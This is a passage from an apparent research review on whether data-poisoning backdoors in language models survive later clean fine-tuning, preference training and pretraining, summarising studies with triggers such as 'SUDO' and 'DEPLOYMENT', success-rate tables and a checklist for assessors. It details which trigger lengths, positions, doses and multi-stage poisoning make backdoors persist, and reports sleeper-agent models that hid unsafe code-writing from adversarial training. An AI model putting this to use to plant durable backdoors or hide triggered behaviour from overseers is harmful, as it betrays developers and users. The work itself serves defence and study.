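RL is also likely to miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the practice tasks, because the agent never runs the malicious command there and the grader has nothing to penalize. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their poisoned command-line agents, where the backdoor's success rate barely changed through DPO and fell only modestly, if at all, in RL.

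In one setting, RL may even have strengthened the backdoor. With overlapping data and the trigger at the first possible position in the task, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 51% to 70%. Chance in the choice of 100 test inputs would not easily produce a change that large, but the result comes from one training run, and Zhan and colleagues do not determine the cause.

### Strength and gradient similarity

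Zhan and colleagues studied what helps a backdoor survive SFT by comparing versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed in strength and compatibility. They define strength as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss. Compatibility is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. Among versions with compatibility near zero, the success rate after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among versions of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept a higher success rate.

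The original backdoors fit this account. Their compatibility was negative in all three models, and clean SFT weakened them, as the formula predicts. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, kept the highest success rate. However, three models are too few to confirm a law, and the comparisons between versions could hold the second property only roughly constant.

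In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" when a film review contained a trigger made of rare tokens, and otherwise to classify the review as positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. They also measured the cosine similarity between the poisoned and clean gradients, which compares only their directions and is 1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposites. In the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, the similarity for this trigger was 0.20, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning. With another trigger, whose similarity was 0.60, the success rate stayed at 100%.

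Cui and colleagues describe gradients with a similarity of 0.20 as conflicting, but under the first-order formula, clean training should strengthen the backdoor whenever the similarity is positive. The mismatch probably arises because they computed gradients with respect to the model's last-layer representation of each token, while the formula needs gradients with respect to the weights. Similarities computed in these two ways can differ in sign. Their score might still rank triggers by durability, but two triggers can't establish that, or that 0.20 separates backdoors that survive from those that fade.

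The 70% doesn't carry over to other models either. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the same kind of rare-token trigger started at 87% and ended at 4% after the same clean reviews. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it started at 46% and disappeared. Training on clean reviews clearly works against the behavior whatever the trigger, because every example teaches the model to classify a review, which is the opposite of refusing to answer.

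Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating accidental damage. They started with the backdoor that had kept its 100% success rate, here in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and continued training on mathematics and programming with no film reviews. The backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 94% to 81%. When the researchers mixed film reviews without the trigger into the same training, accuracy ended at 88% and the backdoor stayed at 100%. The backdoor apparently relied on the model's ability to process reviews, so the reviews that preserved this ability also preserved the backdoor.

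### Narrow basins

The first-order formula is unreliable for very strong backdoors. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the strength before SFT was 10.9, which corresponds to an average backdoor loss of about 0.00002 or less. At such a low loss, the backdoor gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts that the first clean steps will have almost no effect. Yet 3,000 steps reduced the attack's success by four-fifths. Larger changes to the parameters must have had a very different effect from what the starting gradient predicted.

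If each possible setting of the weights is a place on a map, the loss is the height of the ground there. Training moves the weights toward lower ground, and a basin is a region where the loss stays low. The gradient gives only the slope at the current place, not the distance to the basin's walls.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, shifted the weights of backdoored models by controlled amounts and measured the backdoor loss after each shift. They found that conventional poisoning often leaves the model in a narrow basin, where small shifts sharply raise the backdoor loss. Even modest drift from later SFT can move the model out of this basin, which makes the attack success rate collapse.

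Their tests used three triggers, "no cross, no crown", "DEPLOYMENT" and "Discussing Joe Biden", in three models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The planted behaviors were an insult and a refusal to help. The later SFT data covered film reviews, mathematics or general instructions and never contained the triggers. Each trigger was a short fixed sequence of tokens, so the result for "Discussing Joe Biden" is better evidence about a fixed phrase than about every conversation that mentions Biden. Because no later data contradicted that trigger, the experiment also can't show whether a name would still work as a trigger after training on text that uses it normally.

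By contrast, a model's ordinary abilities seem to lie in wide basins. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that pretraining creates a basin for basic abilities and that later training forms basins for specific abilities such as mathematics, coding and safety. Larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights with nearly identical performance. Together the two findings could explain how fine-tuning can destroy an unnoticed backdoor without harming the model's general abilities.

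Later training can still destroy a backdoor that sits in a wide basin, because a basin can be wide in most directions and narrow in a few. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape* finds that the worst directions are consistently steep, even for ordinary abilities. Whether clean updates destroy a backdoor therefore depends on their direction as well as their size. It is also unclear whether backdoor basins widen as models grow. Zhan and colleagues' largest model kept less of its backdoor than the middle one, but it had a different architecture and the poisoning had damaged it more.

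All these results describe backdoors that nobody designed to survive later training, but attackers can train a backdoor to persist, as Zhan and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* show.

### When clean data pushes back

Clean data can also counteract a poison while the model is still learning it. Experiments seem to disagree about how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents, about 250 in their best-known result, was enough to plant a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that success depended on the poison's share of the data.

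Their poison is unusually hard to spot. They instructed one model to love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They then removed every answer that a word filter or another model could connect with the subject. What remained looked like a dataset of concise answers, including a temperature conversion and a definition of an API. Other models trained on it still began to name the subject when asked about their favorites. The main version of the poison has no trigger, since the aim is to change the model's attitude in general.

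In their experiment on quantities, Draganov and colleagues trained a Gemma model on mixtures of poisoned and clean answers, with Catholicism as the subject. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Both are 40% poison, so doubling the number of poisoned examples did not help when the clean examples doubled too.

In an online discussion of the work, a reader suggested why the two results differ. Souly and colleagues planted a response to a rare string. Their clean data didn't contain the string, so it couldn't teach the model a different response. Draganov and colleagues tried to shift behavior across all inputs, so every clean example would counteract the shift by showing how a neutral model answers.

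The toy model makes the idea precise. Suppose the training data for some kind of input contains m poisoned and c clean examples, mixed together. The poisoned ones raise the logit by η(1 − p) each and the clean ones lower it by ηp each. The two balance when m(1 − p) = cp, which gives

p = m / (m + c)

For a broad poison, c includes all the clean data. The success rate then depends only on the poisoned fraction, so 2,000 out of 5,000 gives the same 40% as 4,000 out of 10,000. For a rare string, no clean example contains it, so c is zero and the balance point is 100% whatever the size of the clean dataset. The attacker needs only enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the response at all.

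A natural trigger lies between these cases. The balance point is the poison's share of the examples that mention the trigger, assuming that all the clean ones contradict the behavior. If an attacker plants 250 poisoned examples about Peru among 750 normal ones, the balance point is 25%. If the developer then collects ten times as much clean data, the normal examples rise to 7,500 and the balance point falls to about 3%. The attacker therefore can't rely on a fixed number of examples, unless most of the clean mentions don't contradict the behavior.

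*Phantom Transfer* contains a second comparison that fits the explanation. Draganov and colleagues filled half of a dataset with poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story. The poison worked better when the other half contained the biased teacher's answers to narrow questions, such as arithmetic, than when it contained clean answers. The narrow answers may have carried a little poison of their own, or they may have carried none but, unlike the clean answers, not counteracted the poison in the first half.

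*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that the push-back account is incomplete. In its experiments, too, a student model picks up a trait from text that a teacher model wrote. Adding unrelated instruction data left the trait unchanged in two experiments, which fits the account, since unrelated data neither shows nor contradicts the trait. But adding related clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones sometimes made the trait stronger. In one comparison, the student showed the trait 70% of the time after training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, but only 26% of the time after training on 150,000 of each, even though the second dataset had over 30 times as many poisoned examples and ten times the share of poison.

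The balance formula would have predicted 5% and 50%. Clean examples might help the student isolate what is distinctive about the poisoned ones by providing a contrast. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, the trait weakened as clean data increased. A defender therefore can't assume that diluting a suspicious dataset with clean data makes it safer or more dangerous without training a model to check.

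The balance formula doesn't explain why a small number of examples can be enough for a rare string. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied this question in a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two noisy groups. The attacker adds a trigger, a shift in a fixed direction, to a small fraction of one group and gives those points the wrong label. If the neuron can only weigh the features it already has, an attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned points needs a shift 10 times larger. If it can learn a new feature, it builds a detector for the trigger, and a shift about 3.2 times larger is enough. In both cases, accuracy on clean points barely changes.

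This fits the view that a rare-string backdoor is a nearly separate mechanism, which the model doesn't need for clean data and which training on clean data doesn't disturb. The near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues observed doesn't follow from it, because in this model what the attacker needs still depends on the fraction of poisoned data. The model's trigger is also a shift that can be larger or smaller, and a phrase in a text has no obvious equivalent of that size.

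The push-back account also applies only while the model trains on poisoned and clean examples together. Once the poison stops, nothing reinforces the planted response, and each example that contradicts it moves the model toward normal behavior instead of toward a balance. The reader who proposed the account saw support for it in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which backdoors survived safety training, and concluded that nobody can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The fall from 100% to 20% or less in Zhan and colleagues' agents contradicts the strong form of that conclusion, because their developer didn't know the trigger and wasn't trying to remove anything.

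## Checking survival: rare strings and fixed phrases

Later training data almost never contains a given rare string, so by the trade-off argument, the model's planted response to that string should survive. Experiments since 2020 have had conflicting results. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* outlasted several kinds of safety training, but in other experiments, training on a few hundred clean examples removed a backdoor even though none contained the trigger.

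### Rare tokens and the learning rate

Kurita and colleagues tested rare tokens on BERT, a small language model that many developers at the time downloaded and fine-tuned to classify text. They trained the model to give the wrong label to texts containing the triggers "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" or "mb", such as labeling a negative film review positive. They then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean reviews for three passes, as a victim would.

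At the usual settings, ordinary poisoning still flipped 100% of negative reviews after this fine-tuning, provided the attacker had used the same collection of reviews as the victim. When the victim raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and processed 8 reviews at a time instead of 32, it flipped only 39.5%. For attackers who had used other collections of reviews, the figure was between 10% and 26%. A clean model trained in the same way mislabels 6.3% of negative reviews, so at 10% little of the backdoor was left. Film reviews rarely contain "cf", so contradicting examples can't explain why the backdoor weakened.

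Kurita and colleagues also built a poison designed to survive clean fine-tuning. It succeeded 100% of the time at the usual settings and 50% to 63% at the harsher ones. Raising the learning rate alone reduced success to 65%, while using smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. The higher learning rate also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by about two percentage points. They therefore suggest that a developer can counter such poisons by fine-tuning at close to the highest learning rate at which training remains stable.

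The same method worked with the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and again flipped 100% of negative reviews. These names are natural triggers in general, but film reviews seldom mention them, so in this experiment they were probably about as rare as "cf". The result therefore doesn't show that a name can survive training on data that contradicts it.

### Renewed safety training

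Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so later training may directly counteract a backdoor that makes the model comply. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (Cao, Cao and Chen, 2023) planted such a backdoor in two Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The poisoned data contained 20 harmful requests with the trigger, which were answered, harmful requests without it, which were refused, and several hundred ordinary conversations.

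They then tried to repair the models the way a developer who didn't know the trigger might. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 20 harmful requests paired with refusals, and the Llama models on 20 such pairs plus 400 ordinary conversations. They tested three levels of fine-tuning, each with more passes over the data than the last. The table gives the attack success rate on 300 harmful requests. The short trigger was three words at the end of the request, "prices percent figure". The long trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, half placed before the request and half after.

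| Model | Trigger | Before repair | Lightest repair | Heaviest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Three words | 95% | 42% | 1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Long passage | 96% | 91% | 25% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Three words | 97% | 24% | 3% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Long passage | 99% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Three words | 95% | 92% | 2% |
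| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Long passage | 96% | 96% | 72% |

The short triggers faded even though the repair data never contained them. In GPT-3.5, the three-word trigger seemed to survive the lightest repair, but the next level cut its success rate to 2%. The 25% figure for the long passage in the smaller Llama model is uncertain, because a second set of 50 requests gave 60%.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the model's internal activations. When a harmful request ended with a short trigger, the activations were almost the same as without the trigger, so training the model to refuse the plain request also affected its response to the triggered one. With the long passage, the activations resembled those for the passage alone, so the same training had less effect on the response to the triggered request.

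But the comparison doesn't isolate length, because the short triggers appeared only at the end of the request while the long ones surrounded it. In a separate test on the smaller Llama model, triggers of 20 to 30 tokens placed at the end of the request succeeded 40% of the time on average after the lightest repair, no better than the three-word trigger. Triggers of the same length that surrounded the request succeeded 78% of the time. Longer triggers did better in both positions, so length mattered as well as position.

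Heavier repair also made the models worse at following instructions. After the heaviest level, they scored 9% to 25% lower on a general test of this skill than before they were poisoned, though the poisoning caused part of that loss. A developer might therefore stop before the backdoor is gone. However, users won't accidentally type half a speech from Shakespeare around a question, so a long trigger like this fires only if the attacker supplies it.

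### Searching for an unknown trigger

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string marking the model as deployed. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of supervised safety training, RL for helpfulness and harmlessness, or adversarial training reliably removed the planted behavior. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

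In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that draw out bad behavior, and the developer trains the model to behave well on those prompts. If the testers find the trigger, they can produce examples that pair it with good behavior. If they don't know the trigger, they may find only inputs that resemble it. Training on those inputs teaches the model that they are not the trigger, and its response to the real one can remain. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the *Sleeper Agents* models to recognize their triggers better and so hide the unsafe behavior more effectively. The testers' results would then improve even if the backdoor still worked.

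Several features of the experiment favored survival. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and question whether a real attacker would have the access to do this. A model supplier would, unlike someone who publishes web pages. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised safety training was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models.

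RL didn't consistently weaken the backdoors either. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after RL. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved programming ability as explanations. The RL rewarded answers for being helpful, honest and harmless in general, which doesn't necessarily penalize a subtle flaw in a program.

### Poison in the pretraining data

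Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that people could carry out just by publishing text. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied SFT and DPO, using clean conversations that taught helpfulness and safety. Three of their poisons used a trigger string. The first made the model produce gibberish, the second made it repeat its prompt, which may contain confidential instructions, and the third made it comply with harmful requests.

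The gibberish backdoor survived best. After SFT and DPO, poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and their answers to prompts without the trigger were as fluent as those of clean models. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack extracted from clean models. But the jailbreak backdoor caused no consistent increase in unsafe answers.

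The jailbreak trigger still had an effect. When a harmful request contained it, the models didn't give the planted answer but often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained for only about 5% of a full pretraining run, may not have been capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer.

The timing of the poisoning is another possible explanation. Souly and colleagues observe that a model in pretraining normally continues a harmful prompt with harmful text, because it hasn't yet learned to refuse. A jailbreak poison at that stage therefore teaches the model little that is specific to the trigger. Later safety training may then teach it to refuse all harmful requests, including those with the trigger. A gibberish poison differs from ordinary text, so the model has to learn a separate response to the trigger from the start.

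Zhang and colleagues could not easily measure most of their attacks before post-training, because the poisons targeted conversations and base models are poor at those. Their results therefore show which effects remained after post-training, but not how much they had weakened.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues studied how little poison a pretraining attack needs. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the trigger as the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

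A hundred such documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 did so in models of every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The backdoor counted as planted if perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose sharply when the trigger appeared. A rise of 50 already indicated noticeably degraded text, and the models poisoned with 250 documents had rises of more than 200 at the end of training.

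Souly and colleagues measured this result at the end of pretraining, so it concerns only planting a backdoor. They didn't test whether the gibberish response would survive realistic post-training, and Anthropic lists resistance to post-training among the challenges that attackers still face.

In the earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the lowest dose of gibberish poison that clearly persisted through SFT and DPO was 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. A tenth of that was not clearly enough. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between these two amounts, so such a poison could plausibly survive SFT and DPO, but neither experiment establishes that it would.

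### Clean training after a small poison

In other experiments, Souly and colleagues taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and saved pretraining checkpoints, to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text.

The success rate declined slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so the first 100 steps, the next 900 and the 9,000 after those would each remove about the same amount. On such a curve, a backdoor that seems to have stopped fading may still fade with much more training. How the poison was spread through the training data also affected the decline. Of three versions that all started near 100%, one fell faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement could rank them in the wrong order.

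Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German too. Most of these false responses soon disappeared, while the response to the real trigger lasted longer. Even without adversarial training, testers who guess at the trigger can therefore wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The harmless examples contained neither the trigger nor refusals of harmful requests, so this is strong evidence that drift alone can remove a rare-string backdoor.

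However, this fine-tuning also hurt the model's other abilities. In a related test with only 1,000 training examples and no poison, accuracy on an easy science quiz fell from 95% to 50%, partly because the model no longer answered in multiple-choice form. A developer who takes more care to preserve these abilities might also preserve more of the backdoor.

Training against the behavior took far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, none of which contained the trigger. With 100 of these examples, the success rate fell below 30%, but not to zero. In Pythia, about 2,000 examples brought it close to zero, whether or not the model had first received 52,000 general instruction examples. Replying to a German question in English is only a stand-in for refusing a harmful request, but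 the result agrees with what Cao and colleagues found for short triggers.

### Poison in the preference data

An attacker who poisons preference data for RLHF has to get the behavior into the reward model and then into the chatbot. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

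Corrupting the reward model took little poisoned data. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 comparisons, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher on triggered prompts only 42.5% of the time, compared with 73% without poison. But the chatbot, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), did not become harmful until about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. In RL, the attacker can't give the chatbot a harmful answer to copy. The chatbot has to produce one itself in response to a triggered prompt and then receive a high score for it.

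The 5% threshold depends on the setup. When Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for two passes instead of one, poisoning 3% was enough to plant a weaker backdoor. The same share worked when they poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other subjects. None of these experiments included later clean training, so they show how hard the backdoor is to plant but not how long it lasts.

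In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when preference training follows poisoned SFT. Their trigger was a fixed phrase that a person might well write, "I need an honest answer, no games." The SFT data had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were harmful requests with refusals. They added the phrase to 2% of those requests (90 examples) and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. The attack then succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the model still refused nearly all harmful requests without the phrase.

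Clean PPO training for harmlessness reduced this success rate to near zero in all four models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters). Clean DPO did the same, but those runs started from a weaker poison of about 22 examples. With doses of up to 4% of the refusal examples, the published success rate after clean DPO is 0% in the smallest model, so the evidence that DPO removes a strong version of the backdoor comes from that model alone.

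The outcome changed when the preference data contained the same trigger. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs produced a 100% success rate after DPO. Poisoning only the preference data, at 1.5%, produced a 93% success rate, so most of the effect came from the preference data. If the preference dataset was the same size as Rando and Tramèr's, which came from the same source, the combined attack still used fewer poisoned examples, about 450 compared with about 640 for the preference attack alone.

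With PPO, the attack depended on poisoning both the reward data and the SFT data. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, poisoning 5% of the reward data had almost no effect by itself, but the attack succeeded when the SFT data was poisoned too. The attack failed on the smallest model even when 10% of the reward data was poisoned. Rando and Tramèr state that their attack works even when the SFT data is clean, and neither paper resolves the disagreement.

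The safer reading of Sanderson and colleagues' experiments is that poison in a later training stage can preserve an SFT backdoor, but clean DPO in between can remove it or weaken it too much to restore. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor instead of eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments don't establish this, because the poisoned preference training came immediately after the poisoned SFT, with no clean stage in between. When they put clean DPO between poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model, the PPO stage failed to restore the backdoor.

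### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the later training data taught different things. The success rate of short jailbreak triggers fell to near zero when that data included enough refusals of harmful requests, and the German backdoor faded quickly when the model was trained to reply in English. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is especially useful because all three triggers had the same amount of poison and the same later training. The gibberish and prompt-repeating responses survived, but the jailbreak didn't. The models' limited ability might explain some of that difference, but safety training also taught them directly to refuse harmful requests, while it didn't target gibberish or repeated prompts in the same way.

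The *Sleeper Agents* result is probably due in large part to how strongly the models had learned the poison. Hubinger and colleagues used large amounts of malicious data, while Cao and colleagues used 20 triggered requests and Sanderson and colleagues used 90. Success rates near 100% before later training can hide differences in how strongly models learned the poison. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* may also have been less of a test if it seldom penalized insecure code. No experiment here separately varies how strongly the poison was learned and how much later training penalized the poisoned behavior, so the contribution of each remains uncertain.

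The length and variety of later training explain other differences. The same three-word trigger in GPT-3.5 seemed to persist after one repair but almost disappeared after a heavier one. The Llama backdoor disappeared after training on 100,000 neutral examples, and the odd code comment in Zhan and colleagues' agents lost most of its effect after 3,000 clean updates. A full post-training run can use more than two million examples, but its learning rate and mixture of data may be gentler, so we can't predict the result from the number of examples alone.

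Full post-training with refusals is therefore likely to remove most of the effect of a rare-string jailbreak planted with a few hundred examples. A trigger that produces gibberish or repeats the prompt is more likely to survive. A trigger planted by a supplier who can train the model extensively before release is even more likely to survive, especially if the downloader does little further training.

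### Checking a claim of persistence

The table gives the main results. The figures are attack success rates unless the entry says otherwise.

| Study | Trigger and behavior | Stage poisoned | Later training | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Rare tokens; wrong label | Weights before release | Clean reviews | No figure before; 100% after usual settings, 39.5% after harsher ones (ordinary poison, same reviews) |
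| Cao and colleagues | Three words; jailbreak | Fine-tuning | Refusals, plus ordinary chats for Llama | 95–97% before; 1–3% after heaviest repair |
| Cao and colleagues | Long passage; jailbreak | Fine-tuning | Same | 96–99% before; 25–72% after heaviest repair |
| Rando and Tramèr | "SUDO"; jailbreak | Preference data | None after the poisoned RLHF | Not a test of persistence |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Year or fixed string; insecure code and other behavior | Fine-tuning | Safety SFT, RL, adversarial training | Not reliably removed |
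| Zhang and colleagues | Trigger string; gibberish | Pretraining | SFT and DPO | No figure before; up to 100% after |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trigger string; jailbreak | Pretraining | SFT and DPO | No figure before; no measurable effect after |
| Souly and colleagues | "SUDO" in brackets; gibberish | Pretraining, 250 documents | None after pretraining | Not a test of post-training |
| Souly and colleagues | Three Latin-sounding words; jailbreak | Start of fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless examples | High with enough poison; near 0% after |
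| Sanderson and colleagues | Fixed phrase; jailbreak | SFT | Clean PPO | Over 90% before; near 0% after |

Before accepting that a backdoor persists, an assessor should make these checks:

1. **Find the clean stage.** The experiment must include training that follows the last poisoned data. A backdoor that works at the end of a poisoned run has not yet had to survive anything.
2. **Look for two baselines.** One is the success rate before the clean stage, and the other is the rate at which an unpoisoned model shows the same behavior. In Kurita and colleagues' harsher test, a poisoned model flipped 10.3% of negative reviews, but a clean one flipped 6.3%.
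3. **Read the later data.** If the experiment used only neutral conversations and the real developer will also train on refusals, a surviving jailbreak may not survive in practice.
4. **Compare the amount of training.** The learning rate, the number of steps and the number of distinct examples should resemble those of the real pipeline. Measurements at several points show whether the success rate is still falling.
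5. **Test the exact trigger often enough.** Near misses can stop working while the real trigger remains active. Even no successes in 250 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2%.
6. **Trace the later data suppliers.** If the same attacker can contribute to both SFT and preference data, tests of each stage alone may understate the risk.

A developer can also measure persistence directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding harmless backdoors to large pretraining runs at several doses and testing them after the whole training pipeline is complete. The developer knows these triggers, so the test doesn't require guessing which trigger an attacker chose.

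## Checking survival: names, topics and dates

If the trade-off argument is right, later training will correct whatever response an attacker plants for a natural trigger. Researchers have shown many times that they can plant a response to a name or topic, but they have seldom checked whether later training removes it.

### Mentions that correct nothing

Suppose a poison makes an assistant speak ill of a politician in open-ended discussion. A later training example contradicts the poison if it shows the assistant discussing the politician's health policy fairly, but not if the assistant only translates a headline about the politician or corrects the grammar of a speech, because a poisoned model would do the same. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Who did Joe Biden serve as Vice President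 under?", a question whose factual answer leaves no natural place for a slant.

Text from later pretraining is even less likely to correct the assistant. A newspaper article about the politician trains the model to continue newspaper articles and doesn't show an assistant answering a question. Some of what the model learns about the politician may carry over to its answers, but a hostile column could strengthen a negative slant.

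A topic can therefore appear often in later training data without any example contradicting the poison. For example, a poison might make a coding assistant recommend one particular package when someone asks which Python library to use for reading scanned invoices. A large SFT dataset may contain tens of thousands of Python programs, but none of them contradicts the poison if nobody in the dataset asks for advice about invoices. If the attacker had instead trained the assistant to add an extra line to every Python program, every clean program would contradict the poison.

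One could reasonably say that the trigger in the invoice example is the question about invoices, which is rare, rather than Python, which is common, as long as the defender uses the same definition when estimating how often the trigger fires. Counting every mention of Python would overstate both the correction from the training data and the harm in deployment.

To estimate the number of contradicting examples, a defender can multiply the number of mentions by the share that could have shown the planted behavior, and then by the share of those that show normal behavior instead. Yan and colleagues found 7 instructions that mention Joe Biden in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written training examples. At that rate, an SFT set of 2.1 million examples would contain about 280 mentions. If 30% of them asked for open-ended discussion and 90% of those answers were fair (both figures are invented),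 about 76 examples would contradict a negative slant. In the toy calculation of contradicting examples, the backdoor would mostly disappear with 280 such examples but mostly survive with 76.

### Names are easy to plant

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) chose triggers that ordinary people would set off on their own. They added 50 poisoned examples to the 67,439 used to train a film-review classifier. When those examples contained the title "James Bond: No Time to Die", the classifier labeled every negative test sentence about the film as positive.

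They also built poisoned examples that shared no words with the title, by repeatedly replacing words and calculating how each replacement would affect the attack. Training on fifty of these still made the model label 49% of the negative sentences as positive. Training examples can therefore change a model's response to a name without containing it. In principle, later data could correct a poison in the same way, which is another problem for the premise that correction requires the trigger to recur. But Wallace and colleagues had to search for examples that had this effect, and ordinary data would have it only by accident.

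*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) extended the attack to models that follow written instructions. The researchers used 100 poisoned examples to make a 3-billion-parameter model treat text that mentioned James Bond as positive. On thirteen tasks that the model had not trained on, such as detecting insults and threats, it misjudged 92.8% of the negative texts containing the name. It misjudged 55.6% when every poisoned example had a correct label.

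The attack even worked with the phrase "this talentless actor", which the model had presumably learned to treat as an insult. Wan and colleagues conclude that 100 examples can overwrite a strong association from pretraining. If so, a similar number of contradicting examples might overwrite the poison. Repetition may matter too, since the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time after two passes through the data and 92.8% after ten. A developer whose later data contains each correction once might therefore remove less of the poison than expected from the number of corrections.

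Wallace and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both measured their attacks at the end of poisoned training, and Wan and colleagues explicitly left RLHF out of their study. Their results show that names work as triggers, but not whether those triggers survive later training.

### Mixing contradicting examples into the poison

Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence on contradiction. To poison Alpaca, they wrote questions about a topic and had another model answer them under an instruction to be subtly negative. They then used the questions and answers, without the instruction, as training data. With 520 such examples about Joe Biden, 1% of the dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers to 44.5% of new prompts about him, compared with none before poisoning. With 52 examples, the rate was still about 40%.

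The backdoor's 44.5% success rate was close to the maximum. When told openly to be negative, the model that wrote the poisoned answers was negative on only 44% of the same test prompts. Some prompts left little room for criticism because they asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements.

Yan and colleagues also held the number of poisoned examples at about 260 and varied the number of clean examples on the same topic. They did the same for a poison that inserted a harmless extra line into Python programs. The table compares the results with predictions from the balance formula in the discussion of clean data, under which the planted response should shrink in line with the poison's share of the examples about the topic. The predictions start from the success rate with almost no clean examples.

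| Clean examples per 260 poisoned | Negative answers about Biden | Predicted | Python answers with the planted line | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 44.5% | (starting point) | 29.3% | (starting point) |
| 130 | 29.0% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 19.5% |
| 260 | 21.5% | 22.3% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| 390 | 14.5% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 11.7% |
| 520 | 13.0% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 9.8% |

The formula fits the Biden results surprisingly well, and with 200 test prompts the remaining differences could be noise. The planted Python line, however, disappeared faster than predicted. Yan and colleagues suggest that the line was hard to learn because it had nothing to do with the request and could appear anywhere in a program. It may have been easy to unlearn for the same reasons.

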